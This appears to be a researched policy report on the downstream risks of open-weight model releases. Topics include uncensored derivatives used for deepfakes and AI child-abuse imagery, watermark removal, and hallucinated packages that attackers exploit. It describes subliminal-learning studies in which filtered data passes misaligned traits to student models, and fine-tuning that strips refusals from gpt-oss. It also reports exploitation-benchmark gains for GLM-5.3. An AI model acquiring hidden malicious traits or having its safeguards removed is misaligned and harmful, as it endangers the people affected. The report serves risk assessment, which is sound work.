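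Of the Flux derivatives, 29% depicted real people, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux caused much of the increase because it produced better images and was cheap to customise. The timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

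The two families also show why the period an assessment covers matters. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and an assessment that covered its first few months would have found very few of these models. More than two years later, Civitai users were uploading almost 2,400 a month. With Flux, the problem was obvious within five months, because the tutorials, hosting site and users were already there. Black Forest Labs could have predicted much of this misuse from what people had done with Stable Diffusion, whose developers had no comparable example.

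These counts predate Civitai's ban on such models in May 2025. If uploads had continued at December's rate, the total would have reached about 46,000 by then, roughly consistent with the 50,000 or more that Civitai deleted.

The number of models people used for sexual images is harder to determine. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), but they had a reason to avoid more explicit tags because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons, and they note that nobody can count the images other people made, because those people made them on their own machines. The 14.9 million downloads are strong evidence of demand, but they can't be converted into a number of victims, since one person may download dozens of models and use none of them, while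 another may make thousands of images with a single model.

### Evidence of criminal use

For language models, the evidence of use comes mainly from applications and online forums. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on the uncensored models in their collection. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering more than one service. The study classifies all the sexual role-play as cybercrime, although role-play between adults and a chatbot is legal in many countries. One application, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and had hosted prompts about child sexual abuse. It had begun to remove them, but some users found ways around its rules.

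The researchers also found 229 applications on GitHub that used these models. Most had benign purposes, and only 14 were designed for services the study classed as malicious.

The most direct evidence of interest among criminals comes from three underground forums, where Lin and colleagues found that 32 of 16,106 listings mentioned the uncensored models. About 20 advertised applications, and the others explained how to build one. This is a small number, but the researchers searched by model name and would have missed sellers who renamed the models, as Muah.AI had done. One of the products, WormGPT, was advertised as running on GPT-J, a 2021 model that never had safeguards, so some of this activity doesn't depend on anyone removing a model's safeguards.

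NPR's examples are more alarming but less certain. According to WXXI News, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. The report describes such evidence as anecdotal. It also lists legitimate uses for uncensored models, including cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of terrorist attacks.

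None of these sources estimates how many crimes people committed with the models, or how many of those crimes they would have committed anyway. Of the 52 web applications, 71% also offered closed models or models with safeguards, so they might have stayed in business without the uncensored ones.

The applications show how long a derivative can stay in commercial use. Eighteen of them used the most common uncensored model, MythoMax, a 2023 derivative of Llama 2. Lin and colleagues' data run to July 2025, two years after Meta released Llama 2.

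## Generated outputs that outlast the model

A model's outputs can keep causing harm after everyone has stopped running the model. People share an abusive image or a false claim, a programmer builds generated code into a product where it keeps running, or a developer trains another model on generated text. The company that released the original weights can't end these harms itself. A website has to take down the image, the product's owner has to repair the code, and the developer may have to retrain the new model.

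### Images that people keep sharing

The most useful counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

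The problem's apparent growth rate depends heavily on the unit of measurement. The table combines figures from IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) and IWF's *Charity urges for 'zero tolerance' of 'dangerous' AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The combined total for 2024 is an estimate, calculated backwards from the 14% rise.

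| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |

Subtracting the videos leaves fewer than 4,600 still images in 2025, compared with roughly 7,000 in 2024. Still images therefore seem to have fallen by about a third while videos rose sharply, and part of the 2026 jump is a recovery from a low year. But 6,310 in six months is well above the 2024 rate.

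These figures understate how much material exists, because IWF can't see what is on offline devices or in encrypted peer-to-peer networks. The number of images also doesn't give the number of victims. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that some creators make large sets showing the same child. Reports with AI-generated material are still a small share of the total. IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create 'frightening' number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), so the 491 with AI-generated material were about 0.16%.

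IWF reports that offenders still prefer open-source models, which they can run on their own machines without moderation and train on abuse images. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn each other against using cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could identify them. Some forums ban people who use such services. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum.

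That is good evidence about secretive groups, but the IWF doesn't break down its image counts by tool, and other people worry less about being traced. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image editing with its chatbot Grok after reports that users could get it to sexualise pictures of women and children. Grok's image generator runs on the company's own servers.

Each time someone shares an abuse image, new people see it, and the person in it can't control who does. IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which two-thirds of survivors named the endless circulation of the images as a central source of trauma. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates realistic AI images, but a convincing fake of a real child gives that child the same reason to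 fear being recognised.

Offenders can also use generators to make new images of past victims. IWF has documented free add-ons trained on pictures of a survivor it calls Olivia, now in her twenties, whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Deleting every existing add-on would not be enough while the pictures still circulate, because an add-on needs so few pictures that offenders could train new ones. Those add-ons could then produce more images, which could be used to train further add-ons.

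Removal works better on images than on models in one respect, because once an analyst has assessed an image, websites can recognise copies by their hash and block them automatically. But a newly generated image has a new hash, so someone has to find and assess it before websites can block copies.

False claims are harder to trace than images because people repeat them in their own words. After a few retellings, none of the generated text may be left, even though the claim is still spreading. Bengio and colleagues consider the use of AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery well documented, but note that there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are.

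### Labels and watermarks

If every generated image or text carried a reliable label, websites could treat it differently and investigators could trace it. Some image files contain metadata naming the model, software and add-ons that produced them, but IWF points out that users can often remove it completely.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is a pattern in the content itself. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) describes a method in which the program running the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups before it chooses each word, and then favours one group. If the groups are equal in size, about 100 words of a 200-word text without the watermark would come from the favoured group. The odds of 140 doing so by chance are less than one in ten million, so anyone with the key who finds that many can be confident that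 the text has the watermark.

The watermark comes from the program that chooses the words, not from the model's weights, and people who run a model on their own machines choose their own program. The original software for Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark to every image, but users could turn it off by deleting a single line of code, as Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues noted in *The Stable Signature* (2023).

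Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, so that it appears whichever program someone uses. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove such marks too, by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or changing how it generates. (Watermarks that identify the model itself, rather than its outputs, are a separate tool for monitoring.)

Labels are still useful because most people have no reason to remove them. They could help a search engine separate ordinary generated pictures from photographs, or help a developer keep generated text out of a training set. They are least effective against people who want to deceive or hide, and a missing label does not prove that content is authentic. Analysts cannot always identify synthetic images by sight either. IWF's experts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know the event never took place.

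### Code that stays in use

Malware generated by a model can run without it. The person who generated the malware can sell it, other criminals can adapt it, and it will work for as long as the systems it attacks have the same weakness. Insecure code generated without malicious intent can last even longer, because companies seldom rewrite software that appears to work.

An error in generated code can start causing harm long after the code was generated. Programmers download ready-made software, called packages, from public registries, and language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker who notices a recurring invented name can register it and upload a malicious package. Anyone who follows the old generated instructions after that will install it.

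*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured how often models invent software packages. Across 576,000 code samples from 16 models, on average at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The gap probably reflects the open models' weaker abilities at the time more than the publication of their weights, and newer models may well do better. Many programmers would notice the mistake at once, because installation fails if the package doesn't exist. The danger is greatest for people who copy the code after an attacker has registered the invented name.

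### Training one model on another's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can pass on abilities without passing on any weights. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples that its R1 model helped produce. The resulting models reason much as R1 does, but their weights derive from Qwen and Llama.

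*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) distinguishes two forms of distillation. In hard-label distillation, the student model trains on text generated by the teacher model, so people with a saved dataset can still do it after the teacher is no longer available. In soft-label distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). This requires running the teacher, and open weights give anyone access to the full set of probabilities.

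A developer who distils from a faulty or safety-stripped model would presumably filter the dataset for harmful text, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that filtering may not be enough.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls. They then asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. Finally, they fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked it for its favourite animal. When both teacher and student were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

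The same procedure transmitted malicious behavior as well as a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave malicious answers to almost 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

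The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose the student starts with weights W and the teacher has weights W + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and Δ is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from other weights, because it differs from the teacher in many other ways.

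Derivatives of a popular open-weight model often meet this condition. If someone generates training data with one fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and uses it to fine-tune another copy of Llama 3.1, the teacher and student have the same starting weights. Closed models also have derivatives that share starting weights, but their developers control who trains what. With open weights, thousands of people fine-tune the same model, and the records on Hugging Face may not show which models' outputs they trained on.

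### How far hidden traits travel

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the teacher and student must share a starting model. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment with small models that differed in only some respects, such as their initial random weights or the order of their training data. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of research models, and for a second family, OLMo, in the last row. Controls are students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

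| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the chosen animal. The effect therefore does not strictly require a shared starting model, though it is far stronger with one. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models with soft labels. But most of their detailed tests used a model with only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language.

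Tests on larger models have mostly had similar results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, on a million lists of numbers generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

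Abilities can also pass between matching models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer unrelated questions. A second Qwen model trained on those answers counted letters better than a control, which scored 26.6%, but remained far below its teacher. A Nemotron model, from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, practically the same as its control's 9.3%.

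Experiments with lists of numbers may understate how often traits transfer between model families in practice, since most developers distil ordinary text. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Draganov and colleagues found that traits could pass between families through natural language. Text can carry much more meaning than a list of numbers, so some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from hints that a filter missed.

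Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical of the effect. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and vanished when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect without LoRA in their smallest Pythia model. Even if LoRA were necessary, the effect would still matter because LoRA is one of the most common ways to make a derivative.

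The evidence shows that filtering a dataset does not guarantee a student free of the teacher's unwanted traits. It doesn't show that harmful traits are spreading this way among real derivatives, because the experimenters chose the traits and arranged the transfer themselves, and most of the traits were fondness for an animal. Makers of derivatives can partly address the risk by testing the student for the teacher's known faults. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a method for identifying acquired traits from a student's LoRA add-on, without seeing the training data.

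### Model collapse

An older worry about generated training data was that it would make future models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation of the model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

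Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each generation of a model trains only on 1,000 sentences generated by the one before. Even if the model learned every frequency perfectly, there would be a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the new sentences mentioned the disease. If none did, no later generation could learn about it.

This assumes that generated data replace the real data each time. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the earlier data and added each generation's outputs to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, reaching ten times the original error after ten generations. With accumulation, the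 error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Their experiments with language, image and molecule models showed the same contrast.

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found theoretical conditions under which larger datasets stop improving a model if even a small, fixed share of the data is generated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) replied in a position paper that researchers were using eight different definitions of model collapse, and that the most catastrophic predictions depended on conditions unlike those in real training.

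Total model collapse looks unlikely because developers can keep old datasets and filter new ones. Losing some rare knowledge or minority writing styles is more plausible. Both outcomes depend on how later developers choose their data, and closed chatbots also add generated text to the web. An assessor deciding on one open-weight release can therefore reasonably give model collapse very little weight.

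### How much to attribute to a release

Outputs from closed models last as long as those from open ones, but a company can reduce the number of new images by restricting its own image service. An assessor judging the marginal risk of an open release should count only the outputs that people would not have made without it, including those they make years later.

Investigators can seldom trace an output to a particular model, and sometimes they can't tell whether AI was involved. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Tracing is harder still when an output has become training data, because a trait may have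 passed through several models from different makers.

Assessors therefore have to estimate how many harmful outputs a release is responsible for. The number is N × p × (1 − s), where N is the total number of harmful outputs, p is the share that people made with the released model or its derivatives, and s is the share of those that they would have made anyway with another tool. For example, if 60% of IWF's 6,310 images came from one family of open-weight models, and 80% of those would have existed anyway, the release would account for about 760 images. If the shares were 90% and 50%, it would account for about 2,840.

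Nobody has measured either share. Metadata left in a sample of images could help estimate p, although it would over-represent careless offenders. Estimating s requires a judgment about which other tools offenders would have accepted. The forum users who refuse to use cloud services would probably have switched to another open-weight model, so for them s depends on whether one of similar quality was available.

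## How a released model's capabilities grow after release

The harm from releasing a model also depends on how much its capabilities grow afterward. A capability test at launch therefore gives only a lower bound on what people will later be able to do with the model.

Suppose testers give a model a set of flawed programs, a debugger and an hour for each program, and it breaks into 20% of them. Anyone who copies that set-up can expect about 20% too, but someone with better tools, more time or cleverer instructions may get more. The best achievable score is the highest that any known method gets from the model. People rarely forget published methods, so the set of known methods keeps growing, and the best achievable score can rise or stay level but not fall.

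Testers try only some of the known methods for improving a model's performance, so their score may be lower than what the model could already reach at launch. More thorough testing can narrow that gap, but it can't include methods invented later.

A model's test score is a lower bound on its ability only if the score is valid. If the model saw the test's answers during training, its real ability may be lower than its score.

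### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide these improvements into three main kinds. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power each time someone runs the model. The model can reason for longer, or generate many answers and combine them. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When it repeatedly combined its own candidate solutions, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, with no change to its weights.

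Systems gain comes from the software around a model, or from fine-tuning the model for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to tools including a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first system of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Several outside groups have since built systems that look for such flaws automatically. Once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it easily.

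Asset gain comes from combining a model with something that its developer and testers don't have. For example, an intelligence agency could give a model its collection of undisclosed software flaws. Few organisations hold such assets, and because the assets are secret, the possible gain is very hard to estimate. Open weights probably make this kind of use easier, because the agency can keep its secrets in-house.

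People often combine these gains. Someone looking for flaws in software might build a tool that recognises them, then pay to run it thousands of times.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a test of general knowledge. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts the improvement from each technique into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement without the technique.

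GPT-J, an open-weight model released in 2021, was later advertised by WormGPT's sellers as the model behind their product. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned GPT-J to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, and named the result Toolformer. The fine-tuning took less than 0.1% of the computation used in GPT-J's original training, which was about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. It ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning GPT-J's 6 billion weights took about 10¹⁹ operations.

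Toolformer, a version of GPT-J trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 times as many as training GPT-J, so the gain on these tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. On question answering, the gain was equivalent to a more than 7-fold increase. Translation did not improve significantly, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

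Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques. The table gives each technique's training cost as a share of the original training cost, and its cost per use as a multiple of the usual cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1× |
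| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| Running a model as an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80× |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1× |

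These techniques are cheap compared with training a new model, so many more people can afford to try them. But the individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took the scores from other papers. When they checked step-by-step reasoning against results from newer models, they found smaller gains. Their definition also assumes that developers train models as efficiently as possible. If GPT-3's training was inefficient, a developer could match GPT-3 with less computing power, and Toolformer's true gain would be lower.

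Most of these techniques help with only some tasks, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model as good in general as one with 20 times the training. An assessor also can't multiply the 2023 figures together and apply the result to a new model. For example, developers now train models to reason step by step, so a launch test in 2026 already includes most of the gain from that technique.

Goemans and colleagues cite this work as evidence that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training, and suggest that asset gains could be large. Only two techniques in the 2023 survey have estimated gains above 1,000-fold. One combined cleaner data with choosing the most common of many answers, and the other used human feedback to teach a model to follow instructions. Neither involved secret data, so the size of asset gains is still largely a guess.

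### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai provides a much more recent example of how far the same starting model can improve. It released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 22 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 less than eight weeks later. According to Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and all the improvements came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge quantity of text.

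The scores below come from that page and from Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*. All are percentages except those in the last row, which are numbers of tasks out of 869.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working through a computer's command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (a newer version) | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
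| CyberGym (finding software flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting flaws within six hours) | 39 | 130 |

The measured improvement depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 already scored close to the maximum on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so that test could show little further improvement. On version 3.0 it failed almost every task, and an assessor could easily have concluded that it could not do such work. GLM-5.3 scored six times higher on that version.

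Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but some outside tests also show gains. On FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects that another company runs, GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, up from 53 for GLM-5.2. The new model's results on general knowledge are less impressive. In the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that the model probably has a narrower range of abilities than the best closed models, but he considers its benchmark scores real.

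In a rough comparison on ExploitGym, further training improved results far more than extra inference time did. When Z.ai raised the time limit from two hours to six, the number of tasks GLM-5.2 completed rose from 29 to 39. The further-trained GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours.

Z.ai added training data and exercises on finding software flaws. It expected the model to get better at finding flaws, but not to develop the ability to exploit them so quickly. Further training for one purpose, by the developer or anyone else, can therefore also improve a more dangerous ability.

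Higher scores on ExploitBench don't necessarily mean a model can complete an attack, because the benchmark gives partial credit. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 32.2% in Z.ai's tests. But when the US and UK safety institutes evaluated it in July, it didn't achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

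Defenders benefit from the same improvements. Z.ai worked with security teams that ran its models on real software. It reports that, after expert review, the teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, the oldest of which dated back about 40 years.

GLM-5.3 doesn't fit neatly into the categories of Goemans and colleagues, who exclude gains from standard post-training because they regard it as part of making the model. That exclusion makes sense for a closed model, but another company can post-train an open-weight model after its release, and the original developer's launch tests will not cover the result.

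### What an outsider would need

Someone who wanted to repeat this with GLM-5.2's weights could skip initial training, the most expensive stage. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model in the series, describes using 27 trillion tokens for that stage.

The remaining work still requires a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and adjusting all of them usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight. That comes to about 12 terabytes, which would fill 150 chips with 80 GB each. More chips would have to run the model while it attempts its training tasks. LoRA would need much less memory, but nobody has shown that it would produce the same gains here.

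An outsider would also need a training method that works on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The widely used method GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one attempt takes hours, the others can't be used for training until it finishes.

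*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 and kept for GLM-5.3. The model makes one attempt at each task, and a second model, the value model, predicts how well the attempt will go. Training makes behaviour more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse. The method also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it, because learning from out-of-date behaviour can make training unstable.

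The researchers tested this on a smaller Qwen model with 30 billion weights. The new method raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO. In their mathematics experiments, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, while the new method stayed stable for around 1,000. An outsider who chose the wrong method could therefore spend a lot on computing and end up with a worse model.

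Publishing the method doesn't give outsiders everything they need. *Li²SAO* (2026), which tries to improve on the method, says that Z.ai's value model and the process for building it are not public. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) says that users have to adjust the method's limits on out-of-date tokens for each kind of task, though it considers this a reasonable trade-off.

The tasks may be the biggest obstacle. GLM-5.2 had already used the same method, so the method alone can't explain the improvement. Z.ai credits a larger and more varied set of tasks, and more computing power spent on training with them. Some of the tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model gets access to a cluster of computers and has to find out why a training system is slow, fix it, and prove that it's faster and still correct.

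Z.ai used AI agents to build many of these tasks. One agent turned patterns from real work into a task, and another attempted it to check that it was solvable. An automatic grader then had to accept a correct solution and reject an untouched or unfinished one. The company also looked for ways the model could earn a reward without doing the work. This still required a meaningful amount of human labour.

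A large company or a government could probably assemble these resources, but a hobbyist with one graphics card could not. Developers may increasingly be able to buy expertise they lack in-house, since Interconnects reports that American data companies sell training tasks to Chinese developers, though the size of this market is unclear.

However, only one organisation has to do the training if it then publishes the resulting model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after a delay that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) attributed to the model's hacking ability. The model's Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions. The people who downloaded it did not need Z.ai's training expertise to use it.

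### The falling cost of use

A model can also become more dangerous because it gets cheaper to run. Suppose an attacker has $100, and each attempt to exploit a flaw has a 1% chance of success. At $10 an attempt, the attacker can afford ten, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. At $1 an attempt, the attacker can afford 100, and the chance rises to about 63%. This assumes the attempts are independent and the attacker can easily tell when one has worked. Both assumptions are more realistic for software than for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a lab.

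The computation needed for a given level of ability can fall quickly. On Z.ai's own coding test, GLM-5.2 completed 23.4% of tasks at its highest effort setting, generating about 96,000 tokens per task. GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% at a lower effort setting, generating about 50,000 tokens per task. Because the two models are about the same size, GLM-5.3 used roughly half the computation to generate text.

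The company also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Vultr, a cloud company that offers the model, Flash performs better than GLM-5.2 and costs substantially less to run. It uses 18 billion of its weights for each token, compared with 40 billion for GLM-5.2, so each token takes less than half the computation. These comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest, and two months of results from one developer can't establish how fast running costs fall in general.

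The best available performance may get more expensive even while the abilities of earlier models get cheaper. In the Artificial Analysis tests, the average task cost $0.44 with GLM-5.2 and $0.68 with GLM-5.3.

Memory is the main obstacle to running large models at home. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 takes up about 375 GB and GLM-5.3 Flash about 160 GB. A top gaming graphics card has 32 GB, so even the smaller model needs specialised or very expensive equipment.

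Some abilities reach ordinary computers much sooner. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and before the end of the year researchers had matched it on some reasoning tests with the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, which takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per weight. Qwen needed extra computation for each answer, and the result doesn't extend to everything o3-mini can do. Still, if assessors assume that only people with a data centre can run a model at this level, their assessment may be out of date a year after launch.

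### Why some models improve less

New methods don't help every old model. Giving GPT-3 models a few solved examples of a task improved the larger models but helped the smaller ones little. Longer reasoning also did little for most models until developers began training them for it with reinforcement learning. Someone with the weights could try to add that training to an older model, but would face the costs described above.

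Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do. Many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models that were at or near the frontier at the time. They accept that the base model remains important, but reply that later gains let more people reach a dangerous level of ability, even if those gains don't raise the highest level anyone can reach. This reply is strongest for models already close to a dangerous threshold. If a model fails at every step of a task, better tools and repeated attempts are unlikely to be enough.

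Users may also switch to a newer model instead of improving an old one. Once GLM-5.3 was free to download, few people had a reason to spend millions of dollars training GLM-5.2 to the same level.

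## Testing for later misuse before the weights are published

Anyone who downloads a model can change it before misusing it, so tests of the released version can miss much of the risk. Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that these refusal rates measure only the released version.

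A worst-case test measures a modified version of the model. The assessor describes an adversary and, using the resources that adversary would have, makes the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then runs the usual capability tests on the result. If this version stays below the developer's threshold, the argument for release doesn't depend on the model's refusals, but a high refusal rate can't make up for a result above the threshold.

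The worst case depends on the adversary the test assumes. A result for someone with $1 million doesn't cover a government with $100 million, or someone with $1 million five years later.

### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b in two ways. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests so that it would stop refusing, and they trained it further in biology or cybersecurity using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They assumed an adversary with a seven-figure computing budget and the ability to collect specialist training data. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model to be far below the "High" level for that risk and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

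For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked on problems. They also gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it lagged furthest behind experts, but it still did worse than the experts afterward. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

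The researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High". For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally overall. A modest later improvement could therefore make gpt-oss more capable than o3 in biology, though not necessarily enough to reach "High".

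The gap was wider in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, mostly from public competitions, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Its score on those rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On five simulated computer networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

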